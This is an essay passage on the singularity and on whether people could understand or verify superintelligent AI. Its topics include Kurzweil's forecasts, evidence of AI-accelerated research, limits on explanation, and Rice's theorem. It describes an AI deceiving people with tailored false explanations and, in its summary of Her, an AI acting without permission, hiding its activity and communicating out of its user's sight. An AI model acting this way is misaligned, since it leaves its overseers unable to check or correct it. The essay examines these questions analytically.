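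### How Kurzweil chose his curves

The historian Henry Adams projected the future from one impressive curve long before Kurzweil did. Fisher and Severini point out that Adams proposed a "Law of Acceleration" in 1904, extrapolating from the growth of coal mining. He later predicted that technological progress would look like "a straight line to infinity" by 2025 at the latest. He estimated that world coal output had doubled about every ten years during the nineteenth century. If that had continued, output would now be several thousand times its 1900 level, but it is only about ten times as large.

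Alexander Chislenko, who also commented on Vinge's essay in 1998, thought this kind of mistake was natural because people pay most attention to whatever is growing fastest, which is often about to peak. They first plotted population, then energy use, then expansion into space, and by the 1990s computer memory and speed. Each time, all of history seemed to have been leading up to an explosion in the quantity being plotted. Chislenko recalled calculating with his son when the boy would be as tall as a giraffe if his height kept doubling every five years.

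Kurzweil had an answer to this, since he expected each technology to level off and made his claim about the succession of technologies. But that claim depends on what counts as a successor, which he defined very broadly. Fisher and Severini explain that he extended the law back to the first chemical structures after the Big Bang and forward to a universe saturated with intelligence. To support this, he plotted milestones such as the first cells, language and the computer on a logarithmic chart, where the gaps between them shrink towards the present in a nearly straight line.

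A chart like that is easy to produce. If someone lists events from a billion years ago, a hundred million years ago, ten million years ago and so on, each gap will be a tenth of the one before, and the points will lie on a straight line whatever the events were. Most lists of milestones will look something like this because people know more about recent times and find them more interesting. Kurzweil also plotted lists that other people had compiled and got much the same line. This is a fair reply to the charge that he picked events to suit himself, but those lists could have the same bias toward recent events.

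His figures for computing are much better, because they record how many calculations a given sum could buy, but his inferences from them are open to question. The neuroscientist David Linden objected that Kurzweil was mistaking the collection of biological data for biological insight. The cost of sequencing a genome had fallen exponentially, but Linden thought understanding of genetics was growing very slowly. His objection matters more for Vinge's claim than the exact shape of any curve, because it suggests that what people have and what they understand can grow at very different rates.

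### How much people would need to study

Fast growth could make the world hard to follow even if machines were no cleverer than people and no single part of the world was beyond human understanding. Suppose people have just enough time this year to study everything machines produce. If machine output then doubles every year and study time stays the same, people can study half of it next year and a quarter the year after. After five years the share is about 3%, and after ten years it is less than 0.1%.

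But people do not need to study everything. Nobody reads every book in a national library, and people could also ignore much of what machines produce, such as bedtime stories written for other people's children. Random checks also work better than people might expect from the 3%, because their accuracy depends mainly on how many items people check. An inspector who examines 1,000 randomly chosen engineering reports can estimate the proportion that contain mistakes to within about three percentage points, and that margin is nearly the same for a hundred thousand reports as for ten billion.

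Random checks, however, are poor at finding rare but disastrous errors. If one report in a million contains an error that would bring down a bridge, a sample of 1,000 has about one chance in a thousand of including such a report. Checking is also harder if each year's designs build on those of the year before. An engineer who reads only one of the new reports may then understand little of it, like a student who starts a textbook at chapter thirty.

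People also depend only on the machine output they use, and machines may produce it faster than people can use it. Finney worried in 1998 that new ideas would come out of laboratories far faster than society could absorb them. He called the result "social shear", with some people pushing forward, others hanging back and still others trying to hold society together. Hanson answered that there had always been many more ideas than anyone could implement, and that the speed at which people could absorb change had long limited growth. As long as that remains true, the amount people need to understand grows more slowly than the amount machines produce. That would change if machines also chose which inventions to adopt and installed them.

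### Keeping up by merging

Kurzweil answers that human study time will not stay fixed. He expects tiny robots in the bloodstream to connect people's brains to computers during the 2030s, and the non-biological part of their thinking to grow from then on. In his review of the film *Her*, he wrote that AI would not outpace biological humans because they would use it to enhance themselves. On this view, nobody needs to understand superintelligent machines from outside, because people will have become part of them.

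Kurzweil also thought that unenhanced people could partly foresee what lay ahead. In *The Singularity Is Near* he admitted that this was difficult, and compared it to seeing past the event horizon of a black hole, the boundary from which no light escapes. But physicists have drawn conclusions about black holes without entering one, and he believed that people could reason about the Singularity in the same way. The comparison makes his case look a little stronger than it is, because physicists rely on a theory of gravity that they have tested on planets and starlight, and nobody has a comparably tested theory of future societies.

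Vinge had also taken enhancement seriously, calling it intelligence amplification in his 1993 essay. He thought it was probably an easier route to superhuman intelligence than building a separate machine mind, and he counted ordinary tools such as computer networks and better interfaces as part of it. By September 1998 he was less sure, and rated it behind both a very sudden Singularity and no Singularity at all. He expected it to develop slowly at first, perhaps out of seemingly unrelated research, and then possibly to speed up sharply.

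Michael Lorrey, the mailing list member who had called the Singularity a receding horizon, thought that people would never reach the point where understanding failed, because they would always regard themselves as human and whatever lay far ahead as superhuman. Vinge accepted this for enhanced people, and wrote that they "might take it in stride".

Kurzweil's own figures raise a difficulty here. Suppose that a woman's biological brain and her implant do equal amounts of her thinking, and that the implant doubles in power every year while her brain stays the same. After five years her brain does about 3% of the thinking, and after ten years about 0.1%. This is nearly the same arithmetic as before, but now it applies inside her head. Something may well understand the new world, but whether it is still her depends on what makes a person the same over time. Kurzweil thinks of a person as a pattern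 that can continue while its material changes, so he can readily say that it is. Someone who identifies her with her brain would say that only the machine had kept up.

Merging offers much less to people who remain unenhanced. Lorrey expected them to become obsolete in their careers and culture, though he thought there would always be "niches and reservations" for them. Vinge had warned in 1993 that amplifying a few individuals could create a rather sinister elite. Enhanced people might instead help everyone else by acting as interpreters, as a doctor does for a patient. A patient can make sensible choices without having studied medicine, but she has to trust the doctor. Unenhanced people would likewise have to trust their interpreters, and would have no easy way to tell whether an interpreter was explaining a decision or merely making it sound reasonable.

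The number of people left out would depend on how quickly the technology spread. Sandberg observed in 1998 that mobile phones had been toys for rich Swedes in the 1980s and were common a decade later. He thought the gap between groups would grow only if new technologies appeared faster than old ones spread. But enhancements that require brain surgery might spread more slowly than phones did. An enhancement that arrived ten years late would also do little to help people catch up if those who had it first had already doubled their abilities ten times.

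Brain implants are still very far from what Kurzweil described. Neuralink, Elon Musk's implant company, first implanted a device in a person in January 2024, and he used it to move a cursor on a screen. Willett and colleagues (2023), in *A high-performance speech neuroprosthesis*, recorded the brain activity of a woman who could no longer speak intelligibly and turned her attempts at speech into text at 62 words a minute, compared with about 160 for normal speech. With a large vocabulary, the system got roughly one word in four wrong.

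Devices like these carry signals out of the brain to replace speech or movement that a person has lost. Merging would require sending signals in. Cochlear implants already send sound to the auditory nerve, but a wearer who hears a lecture on quantum mechanics still has to understand it. Nobody knows how to send understanding directly to the brain. If AI systems improve as fast as Kurzweil predicts and implants improve as slowly as they have so far, people will depend on very capable machines for a long time without having merged with them.

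### Whether it has already begun

If the singularity is just an exponential curve, as Altman described it in July 2026, it's hard to say why it should be under way now and not a century ago, since Kurzweil's curve for computing was already exponential in 1900. A more definite claim is that AI progress has recently sped up because AI now contributes to AI research. Good described this feedback, and Yudkowsky put it into numbers.

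Some of the most striking evidence concerns pretraining, in which a language model learns to predict the next piece of a text. Its loss, or log-perplexity, measures how well it does this, and is lower when the model gives a higher probability to what actually comes next. *Perplexity and Intelligence*, published in November 2026 by OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, reports the losses of OpenAI's models on a sample of the company's own code. GPT-3.5, the basis of the original ChatGPT, had a loss of about 0.99. A later model with a loss of about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics. If these are natural logarithms, as is usual, the typical probability the models gave the correct next piece rose from about 37% to 47%.

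In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, an analysis for METR, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) fitted two straight lines to these results. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and about 0.156 a year after that, 7.1 times as fast.

That is a remarkable change, but two straight lines that meet at an angle show progress speeding up only once, whereas in Yudkowsky's series each improvement arrives sooner than the last. Loss also cannot improve without limit. Some of any text is unpredictable, so loss has a floor above zero, although nobody knows exactly where it is. The curve must flatten as models approach that floor, and Pachocki expects small gains there to bring larger leaps in intelligence.

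The change may also have an ordinary explanation. The forum user gw (2026) suggested in *gw's Shortform* that OpenAI had struggled for two years to scale up pretraining, then solved the problem and applied two years of human research all at once. Pachocki similarly credited the acceleration mostly to long-term research and investment in computing, and only a smaller part to automation, though he added that AI had contributed meaningfully to the design of the newest models. The philosopher Toby Ord worried that the shape of the curve might be an artefact of the measurement. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz doubted this but thought it possible.

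Loss also doesn't measure a large part of what makes models capable. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, published a falling loss curve for Anthropic's models too, but noted that it does not reflect reinforcement learning, the later stage of training in which models learn skills such as solving scientific problems and writing code. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, reports that OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same loss but scored 127 and 149 on a measure of capability, and that much of the difference came from reinforcement learning.

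Broader measures also point to a speed-up. In *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026), Epoch AI fitted several kinds of curve, including straight lines and hyperbolas like Yudkowsky's, to four measures of capability and checked how well each curve predicted data not used to fit it. Three of the four measures showed strong evidence of acceleration. The researchers traced this to reasoning models, which work through a problem in steps before answering.

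The strongest case that AI is behind the acceleration comes from METR's investigation of Anthropic, which Mowshowitz describes in detail in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. METR estimated that Anthropic's models had been improving about twice as fast since October 2025 as in the year and a half before, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. According to Marketplace's *What happens if AI becomes its own successor?* (2026), researchers thought that about 80% of the acceleration could come from greater use of AI in research. If so, the models would have improved only about 20% faster without that help. Outsiders can't fully check the reasoning, because Anthropic removed the analysis of possible bottlenecks from the public version.

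The pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist disputed this explanation in a comment on *nostalgebraist's Shortform*. OpenAI's progress had also roughly doubled in speed, but that was in 2024, when AI agents were not yet good enough to have caused it. Large-scale training in reasoning was the more likely cause, and nostalgebraist asked why it could not also explain Anthropic's doubling, which came a year or so later. Each company would then have sped up once, for a reason unrelated to AI improving itself. This is a serious objection, and the two explanations predict different things. If training in reasoning caused the change, progress should continue at its new, faster pace, whereas if AI is improving itself, progress should speed up again.

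Direct measurements of AI's help with research are rough. METR (2026) noted that researchers estimated AI had made them about two to four times as productive, and that these estimates were reported with strong caveats. Anthropic's staff were merging eight times as much code a day as before AI, and Thomas Kwa of METR inferred from this that individual researchers were more than twice as productive. On that estimate, most of the extra code did not turn into extra research.

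METR also ran a direct test, described in The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric*. It used the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest in which volunteers compete to train a language model as quickly as possible. Since May 2024 they had cut the time from about 45 minutes to under two minutes, in 82 steps. METR gave six AI models a highly optimised version and let each spend up to $10,000 on improving it. The best two, GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8, made it about 1% and 1.5% faster. METR estimated that a 1% improvement by people cost about $2,500, but stressed that this figure was very uncertain. The result looks a lot like Hanson's objection in practice, since people had already made the easy improvements. But the test dates from July, and OpenAI has released stronger models since.

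Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, drew a sceptical conclusion from how OpenAI and Google use AI internally. Between June and October, the length of real work tasks that OpenAI's models could complete with an 80% success rate grew much more slowly than influential forecasts had projected. Real research is messier than the benchmarks those forecasts relied on. The newsletter *Telling the Future* left open whether a singularity was approaching, even after an OpenAI model had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the most famous in mathematics. It expressed more concern about what large numbers of AI agents might do in the next few years.

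AI is therefore speeding up AI research, but nobody has shown that each round of improvement is making the next one come sooner. Such evidence would establish only the kind of singularity Altman described. Vinge's kind also requires that people can no longer follow what is happening, which none of these curves measures.

Pachocki thought that AI might bring a rush of advances in pretraining as soon as 2027. He thought it would also help researchers monitor AI systems, but probably not fast enough to make the full acceleration acceptable. He proposed that developers agree on levels of loss they would not go below until they were better at understanding and monitoring what their models do. Lorica reports that Anthropic is concerned this would give companies a reason to put more effort into reinforcement learning. That kind of training can make a model much more capable while hardly changing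 its loss, as it did with o3.

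## Theoretical limits on what a human mind can follow

These growth figures don't show whether people could follow a machine much cleverer than they are. Some writers have tried to answer that question by theory, often with chess as the example. If someone could predict every move of Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, she could play as well as Deep Blue by making those moves herself. So people who play worse than Deep Blue can't predict all of its moves, although they can still predict that it will beat them.

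Yudkowsky calls this state of mind Vingean uncertainty. *Vingean uncertainty*, an entry on Arbital, a reference website he helped to found, describes it as being unsure of a smarter agent's exact actions but confident of the outcome. The entry rejects the view that people can know nothing about minds smarter than their own.

### Predicting the result without the moves

Suppose Deep Blue has 20 legal moves in every position, and a novice gives each a 5% chance. He has about one chance in 10^52 of guessing all 40 of Deep Blue's moves in a game. A strong player who guessed each move correctly half the time would still have only about one chance in a trillion. Yet either of them could be nearly certain of the result. Under the Elo rating system, a player rated 800 points above an opponent should score about 99% of the points in their games.

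This confidence does not come from guesses about single moves. Arbital illustrates this with a hypothetical program called RandomBlue, which picks its moves at random using the novice's own probabilities for Deep Blue. He forecasts the same next move for both programs, but he expects to lose to Deep Blue and has a good chance against RandomBlue. A move he thought unlikely is probably a blunder if RandomBlue makes it, but if Deep Blue makes it, the program has probably found something he missed. *Belief in Intelligence* gives a human example. Yudkowsky was too weak a player to tell Kasparov's moves from those of a lesser grandmaster, so he would have guessed the same next move for both. His belief that Kasparov was better was still meaningful because it predicted who would win.

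The novice keeps several of the five abilities, at least in part. He can choose what to use Deep Blue for, and he can predict the result but not the moves. He can check the result, since anyone who knows the rules can recognise checkmate, but he can't check whether a particular move was good. The only explanation he can give for any move is that it probably helps Deep Blue to win. He couldn't repair its play, because he couldn't tell a mistake from a brilliant move.

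This depends on the novice knowing what Deep Blue is trying to do and what counts as success. A government that asked a machine to improve its schools would have no test of success as clear as checkmate. The chess program is also confined to the board. Yudkowsky (2015) observed in *Cognitive uncontainability* that a novice can't imagine everything a chess program might do on the board, but he knows that it won't reach out and upset the board. He would know much less about the limits of a machine that could send emails and hire people.

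The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy (2020), in *Unpredictability of Artificial Intelligence*, concluded that nobody can predict which specific actions a smarter-than-human system will take, even if they know its goals. The chess argument supports only the weaker claim that a beginner will fail to predict some of a better player's moves. A beginner can predict that Deep Blue will take an undefended queen, and in a game as simple as noughts and crosses he can find the best moves as well as any machine can.

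### Deutsch and McGinn

There might be truths for which people could never form the concepts, whereas even a chess novice has the concepts he needs to discuss the game.

The physicist David Deutsch thinks there are no theoretical limits on what a human mind can follow. The forum post *David Deutsch on Universal Explainers and AI* quotes a passage from his book *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011), in which he answers the astrophysicist Martin Rees. Rees had suggested that parts of reality might be beyond human brains, as quantum theory is beyond a chimpanzee. Deutsch replied that if people lack only speed and memory, computers can supply them, much as pencil and paper have for centuries. If people lack something that no machine could supply, he thought, then Rees was claiming that the world cannot be explained, which Deutsch considered little better than believing in the supernatural. In *David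 Deutsch & Humanity's Infinite Reach*, a Christian Transhumanist Association podcast episode, he applied this argument to AI and saw no difference in kind between people and a superintelligence.

The philosopher Colin McGinn argued that people cannot understand how the brain produces consciousness. In a 1989 paper, *Can We Solve the Mind–Body Problem?*, he called a type of mind "cognitively closed" to a property if its ways of forming concepts cannot give it a grasp of that property. He thought people are closed to whatever it is in the brain that produces consciousness, because they learn about the brain by observing it and about consciousness by introspection, and neither can reveal the link between the two. He did not think the link was supernatural, and a mind of another type might understand it. The philosopher Jerry Fodor, describing this view in *Too hard for our kind of mind* in the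 London Review of Books, wrote that people may be "smart in the wrong way".

Deutsch assumes that a mind able to run any program can also come up with any explanation. Only the first ability has a precise mathematical meaning. Hanson's argument that language made human minds general has the same gap. On the Dwarkesh Podcast, the interviewer asked Deutsch whether people who cannot find the expiry date on a driving licence could explain quantum computing. They might fail because of poor schooling or lack of interest, so the example doesn't refute him. But if "can" covers everything a person might do after unlimited study, Deutsch's claim is little help in predicting what real people will understand in time to use it.

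McGinn assumes that human ways of forming concepts are fixed, and that he has correctly identified their limits. Physicists inferred that electrons exist without perceiving one. McGinn thought this kind of inference could not lead from facts about the brain to an explanation of consciousness, but it is hard to be sure what future scientists will be unable to think of. Even if he is right, people have managed quite well without solving the mind–body problem. They would be in more trouble if their water supply depended on a principle they could not understand, but his argument gives no reason to expect that.

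*A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) sets out a version of Deutsch's view for AI, called the Principle of Explanatory Optimism. The principle holds that people could understand even very advanced AI systems if they had enough time, concise explanations and memory aids. A weaker version, that people could understand most of what such a system does, is easier to believe, but the behavior they couldn't understand might include the most important parts.

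### Running a program by hand

Deutsch's remark about pencil and paper has an exact counterpart in the theory of computing. Alan Turing showed in 1936 that any computation can be broken down into very simple steps, which a patient person can carry out. With enough time and paper, that person could run any program, including a superintelligent one.

A reader of Arbital's *Vinge's Principle* asked whether working through Deep Blue's program on paper would count as predicting its moves. It would, but the prediction would come late, because Deep Blue examined about 200 million positions a second. A person who spent one second on each position would need over 1,100 years to reproduce three minutes of its search.

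An Nvidia H100, an AI chip from 2022, can perform roughly 10^15 arithmetic operations a second. A person doing one operation a second would take about 32 million years to repeat one second of the chip's work. If all eight billion people on Earth split the work evenly and never slept, they would finish in about a day and a half. Each person would have done 125,000 operations without knowing what the program was doing.

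Yampolskiy (2019), in *Unexplainability and Incomprehensibility of Artificial Intelligence*, pointed out that programmers could in principle rewrite any neural network as an enormous tree of "if" statements. People could read each statement, but they would not understand the tree. Someone who worked through it by hand could confirm that the machine had followed its program, but would not learn why the program worked or what to change if it gave bad results.

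Deutsch could accept this, because he thinks people understand things by finding explanations, and that computers only help with speed and memory. But then the pencil-and-paper argument shows only that people can follow each step, not that there is an explanation they could hold in their heads.

A commenter on *David Deutsch on Universal Explainers and AI* argued that a limit on how much a mind can hold can become a limit on what kinds of things it can understand. Human memory is finite, and nobody can wipe a brain and load a new one, so some theories may be too big for anyone to entertain. Notes help, but a person has to think of several ideas together to see how they fit. Experts partly get around this by treating many things as one. A chess master, for example, sees a castled king where a novice sees a king, a rook and three pawns. This works when a short description can replace a long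 one.

### Results with no short explanation

*Why We Care About Understanding* (2026) examines the mathematician Gregory Chaitin's slogan "comprehension is compression". A million digits that alternate between 0 and 1 are easy to grasp because a few words describe them all. The first million digits of pi look random, but a short program can print them. A record of a million coin tosses almost certainly has no description much shorter than the record itself.

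Mathematicians measure how far a string of digits can be compressed by the length of the shortest program that produces it, called its Kolmogorov complexity. Most strings have no short program, because there are 2^n strings of n binary digits but fewer than 2^(n − 10) programs that are more than ten digits shorter. So fewer than one string in a thousand can be shortened by more than ten digits.

A process can also be hard to summarise even though its rules are short. The physicist Stephen Wolfram calls a process computationally irreducible if the only way to find out what it will do is to run it. By contrast, an astronomer can calculate where Mars will be in a century without working through every day in between. According to *Why the Valuable Capabilities of LLMs Are Precisely the Unexplainable Ones* (2026), Wolfram argues that people who insisted on understandable machine learning would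 have to give up the power of irreducible processes.

These limits apply to every mind. Even a superintelligence could not find a short description of a random string, or a shortcut through a process that has none. It could only finish the process sooner. Incompressibility might therefore make the world hard to follow, but it does not by itself give machines an understanding that people lack.

A short description is also not enough for understanding. A compressed file is shorter than the novel it contains, but nobody can read it. *Why We Care About Understanding* argues that people understand a subject when they have a mental model of how its parts are related. The model lets them predict things they would otherwise have to store separately, so compression is a by-product of understanding.

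Some theorems imply that a simple explanation of a complex AI cannot be completely accurate, but it may still be useful, just as a street map helps people find the station while leaving out nearly everything else in the city. *Why the Valuable Capabilities of LLMs Are Precisely the Unexplainable Ones* cites a proof that any explanation much simpler than the model it explains must fail on some inputs. *Fundamental Limitation in Explaining AI* (2026) similarly concludes that an AI in a complex environment cannot both perform well and have an explanation that is interpretable and completely faithful. The proofs do not show whether an explanation would fail often, or in cases that matter.

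### The claim that people could check but never know

In *On the Dynamics of Observation and Semantics* (2026), Xiu Li tried to derive a limit on human understanding from physics. Erasing one bit of information releases at least a small amount of heat, so a brain with limited power can process only so many bits a second. Li infers that a mind can take in a change as one meaningful step only if the change's complexity stays below this limit. A superintelligence that used more power would have a higher limit, so people could see that its plans succeeded but not understand why. Li calls this a "Check-but-never-Know" asymmetry.

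The numbers don't support this. Li's limit, in bits a second, is

P / (k T ln 2)

where P is the power available, T is the temperature and k is Boltzmann's constant, which relates temperature to energy. For a brain that uses 20 watts at body temperature, this comes to about 7 × 10^21 bits a second. An AI model with a trillion parameters, stored at 16 bits each, contains 1.6 × 10^13 bits, so the limit would let a person absorb the whole model in a few billionths of a second. Real people read about four words a second. Whatever keeps them from understanding large AI models, it isn't the heat their brains give off.

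The word "never" is also justified only if an AI's strategy cannot be broken down into steps simple enough for people to follow, and Li does not show that this is true of any AI. Li's main example is move 37 of the second game between the program AlphaGo and the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016. Experts first took the move for a mistake, but professional players later gave reasons for it. Li also argues that finite minds cope with a complicated world by building complex wholes from simple parts. People might come to understand a complex strategy the same way.

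Proving that a baffling result has no short explanation would also be hard. Chaitin showed that any fixed set of axioms has a complexity limit, and no proof from those axioms can establish that a particular string exceeds it. People might search for an explanation for centuries without learning whether one exists.

### Why checking can be cheaper than finding

Li is right that people can often check an answer they could not have found. Suppose someone has to find two whole numbers, both greater than one, that multiply to give 8,051. If she divides 8,051 by each prime number in order, she will fail 22 times before she reaches 83, which works. Anyone told that the answer is 83 and 97 can confirm it with one multiplication.

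A school timetable that depends on 50 yes-or-no choices has 2^50 possible versions, or about 10^15. A machine that tests 10^15 versions a second would get through them all in about a second, while a person testing one a second would need over 30 million years. She could still check the winning timetable in an afternoon by making sure that no teacher has two classes at once. But if she asked why this version works, there might be no answer except that it meets all the conditions and the others don't.

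The P versus NP problem is the question of whether every problem whose solutions are quick to check also has solutions that are quick to find. Most computer scientists expect the answer to be no.

Some claims are hard to check. It may take an afternoon to confirm that a timetable works, but far longer to confirm that no better one exists. *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (Gumbau Mezquita, 2026) gives the example of chess. The game has a finite number of positions, about 10^44, so in principle someone could work out the correct move in each, but no computer could ever examine them all.

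*The Generative AI Gold Rush in Theoretical and Computational Research* (2026) describes which kinds of research are easy to check. People can run a program, put a formal proof through a proof checker or repeat a calculation, but checking an open-ended theory takes expert judgement. Yaniv Romano, a professor at the Technion in Israel, warned in the university's *What Happens When Artificial Intelligence Solves Problems Humans Cannot?* (2026) that AI can produce results in seconds that people may need months or years to verify.

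Even someone who checks every step of an explanation may understand little. Yampolskiy suggests that an ideal explanation would prove a decision correct, as when a chess program justifies giving up its queen by showing that it can force checkmate in 12 moves. If the opponent has three possible replies at every turn, the proof contains 3^11, or about 177,000, lines of play. A player could confirm every line and still miss what a good teacher would point out, perhaps that the king has no way out of the corner. *AI and humanity's long conversation* (2026) observes that mathematicians have long treated proof as a stand-in for understanding. Machine-made proofs may provide proof without understanding.

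Doctors still prescribe drugs that nobody can fully explain, as they once did with aspirin. According to Asimov Press' *The Legibility Problem*, one is metformin, a diabetes drug that people have taken for over 70 years. *Why and How to Do Science When AI Is Better at It* (2026) proposes that scientists may use findings like these if they label them as not yet understood, and that they should try hardest to understand the ones whose failure would do the most harm. This seems sensible, because people who don't know why something works may not know when it will stop working. For example, a drug trial on adults shows little about children unless doctors know what the drug does in the body.

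### Yampolskiy's argument that advanced AI must be unexplainable

Yampolskiy's claim depends on a very strict standard, under which a decision is unexplainable if no explanation of it can be both 100% accurate and comprehensible. In his example, a neural network uses 100 facts about an applicant to decide whether to approve her mortgage. A full explanation would list every fact and every number in the network, and would be useless to her. A short one might name the two most important facts, but it would omit the other 98, which also affected the decision. He accepts that very simple systems, such as one that plays noughts and crosses, can be explained to this standard.

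Hardly any explanation describes everything that happened. A mechanic who tells a driver that her car stopped because it ran out of petrol leaves out almost everything that happened in the engine, but she now knows to refill the tank. If a bank says its neural network rejected an application because the applicant's income was too low, it could test that explanation by running the application again with a higher income and seeing whether the network approves it.

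Yampolskiy also offers two mathematical arguments. He represents each decision, together with the data and model behind it, as a whole number, and points out that some numbers cannot be compressed. That is true, but it does not show that the decisions people care about are incompressible. AI models learn from data full of regularities, and a decision that succeeds because of a regularity may have a short explanation that mentions it. He also argues that an AI limited to explainable decisions would sometimes have to reject the best one. This is plausible, and Vinge's point about competition suggests that many developers would not accept worse decisions.

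In the other argument, Yampolskiy compares decisions to mathematical conjectures and explanations to proofs. Kurt Gödel showed that any consistent set of axioms rich enough for arithmetic cannot prove some true statements, and Yampolskiy concludes that some decisions have no explanation. But if a program has reached a decision, the record of its steps proves that it did. Gödel's theorem could at most rule out a proof that the decision was right. Yampolskiy grants that his comparison may not preserve what the decisions are about.

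His more practical warning, which does not depend on this mathematics, is that an advanced AI could give people simple, believable, but false explanations tailored to what each person could follow. Any short explanation leaves things out, and someone who relied on the AI for one would also be relying on it to choose what to leave out.

### What Rice's theorem rules out

People often cite Rice's theorem to argue that nobody could verify an advanced AI. The theorem, which Henry Gordon Rice published in 1953, concerns yes-or-no questions about what a program does, such as whether it will ever give a harmful answer. If the answer is yes for some programs and no for others, no single method can answer the question correctly for every program.

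*Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment* (Melo, Máximo and colleagues, 2025) explains why no checker can always tell safe programs from harmful ones. If such a checker existed, a programmer could write a program that runs the checker on its own code. The program would do something harmful if the verdict was "safe" and behave well if it was "harmful", so the checker would be wrong either way.

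But the theorem is about arbitrary programs, and engineers don't have to accept arbitrary programs. Anyone can tell, without a universal checker, that a program whose only instruction is to print "hello" will print "hello". Melo and colleagues argue that developers could build AI from parts with proven properties and combine them only in ways that preserve those properties. Developers could also add a filter that tests each answer and replaces any bad one with a harmless default. The filter would work even if nobody understood the model, but it would need a reliable test for bad answers, which Melo and colleagues admit is the main difficulty.

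Gumbau Mezquita replied that restricting the programs helps less than it seems. People can in principle verify one fixed, finite system by checking every case, but this may take impossibly long, and no method works for all finite systems. He also extended Rice's theorem to systems that rewrite themselves, showing that no general method can tell whether a safe system will still be safe after its next change. He concluded that only a system whose behavior has stopped changing can be guaranteed to stay safe.

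This conclusion goes too far. Gumbau Mezquita's proof assumes a way of rewriting programs that turns at least one safe program into an unsafe one. A system that made only changes it could prove safe would not fit that assumption and could keep changing, though it would have to give up some good changes that it could not prove safe. He fairly counts such restrictions as a loss of generality, but people might accept that loss. *Incompleteness of AI Safety Verification via Kolmogorov Complexity* (2026) likewise finds that no fixed checker can certify every complex case, but recommends that systems supply a separate proof for each case.

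A proof that a program never does a particular thing would still leave most of the program unexplained. Erden (2025) argues in *Evolution, Future of AI, and Singularity* that designers could go further and make AI that people can understand. He proposes systems that organise what they learn into modules at several levels, each simple enough to examine separately. Understanding a whole system might take several experts, as it does with complex software or a living organism. He cites only early work on such designs. Developers still build the most capable AI by training large neural networks, which are not divided into parts that an expert could study one at a time.

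## What happens in the film Her, and what it shows

Theory can suggest where human understanding might fail, but it gives little idea of what living with such a machine would be like. Spike Jonze's film *Her* (2013) follows a man in a near-future Los Angeles whose operating system becomes his girlfriend, outgrows him within about a year and leaves. The film is best known as a love story, and it is also a fairly careful account of how a person might lose track of a mind he talks to every day.

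### How Theodore loses track of Samantha

This summary follows the screenplay of *Her* (Jonze, 2011), and the finished film may differ in small details. Theodore Twombly writes personal letters for other people. He is lonely and has been putting off signing his divorce papers. He buys an operating system that its makers advertise as a consciousness. The installer asks him a few questions and cuts him off while he is talking about his mother, and then a woman's voice greets him. She has picked the name Samantha from a book of 180,000 names, which she read in two hundredths of a second.

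At first Samantha is an assistant whose work Theodore can follow. She proofreads his letters and marks her corrections in red, so he can see the changes and reject any he dislikes. He can predict roughly what she will do, check the result and decide what to ask for next. But he could never have repaired her, and he has no real explanation of how she works. When he asks, she says that she works by intuition, comes from the personalities of her programmers and grows through experience, which tells him very little. He also gives up checks he could still make. When she finds about 86 emails worth saving among several thousand from an old job, he lets her delete the rest without looking at them himself.

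He soon finds her harder to predict. She admits to fantasising about having a body, and tells him she is "becoming much more than what they programmed". They fall in love. She composes music, joins a physics book club and talks him into an evening with a stranger who acts as her body, which goes badly. Later, on a train, she reveals that a couple of weeks earlier she chose the best of his letters and sent them to a publisher under his name. The publisher wants to print them, and nobody asks the clients whose private letters they are. Theodore is delighted, and he can check her selection by reading it. But he is no longer the only one who decides her purpose, since he hears about this project only after it has succeeded.

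At a cabin in the woods, Samantha introduces Theodore to Alan Watts, a philosopher who died in the 1970s. A group of operating systems has recreated him from his writings. Samantha and Watts have been holding a few dozen conversations at once, partly about feelings that there are no words for. She asks Theodore whether he would mind if she and Watts continued "post-verbally". He says he wouldn't, and then hears only tones and static.

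Until then, Theodore could ask Samantha what she was thinking and follow her answer. Now she can't explain her thoughts to him, and he can't check anything that she and Watts tell each other. Hanson's argument about general language suggests that she could have tried to teach him the missing concepts, but she doesn't, and he goes for a walk. Later he tries to learn on his own from a physics book and gets a quarter of the way through the first chapter.

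While he is reading it, he can't reach her. He runs through the streets in a panic and is on the steps of a subway station when she calls. She had shut down to install an upgrade that she and other systems wrote so that they could run without matter. He had missed her email about it. He then asks whether she is talking to anyone else. She is talking to 8,316 others and is in love with 641 of them.

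These numbers shock Theodore, but he already had all the concepts he needed to understand them. He just didn't know that Samantha had been falling in love with others for several weeks, and she hadn't worked out how to tell him. Nothing in their conversations gave her away, and he found out only because he asked and she answered honestly. People can miss a human partner's affair in the same way, so this part of his ignorance doesn't depend on her being more intelligent than he is.

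Finally, Samantha tells Theodore that all the operating systems are leaving. She compares their life together to a book she loves but now reads so slowly that the spaces between the words are almost infinite, and says she finds herself in those spaces. She says it would be hard to explain where she is going. By this stage Theodore can't predict, explain or check what she does, and once she has gone he can't choose what to use her for either.

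### Whether he ever had control

Theodore has some control at the beginning. Samantha asks before she looks through his hard drive, and she does the tasks he gives her. He can always take out his earpiece, as he does at the cabin. But she helps him only as long as she is willing. When they quarrel about whether she is a person, she hangs up, and he can't make her answer. He never tries to delete her or restore an earlier version, and Jonze leaves it unclear whether he could. The company that made her might know how, but nobody from it ever appears. Unlike the lift passenger, Theodore seems to have no engineers or inspectors to rely on.

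When Theodore learns about the 641 others Samantha loves, he tells her to stop, and she says she can't. This is a problem for Good's hope that a docile machine would tell people how to keep it under control. Samantha is fond of Theodore and answers his questions truthfully, but she doesn't control her own development, so she can't tell him how to control it.

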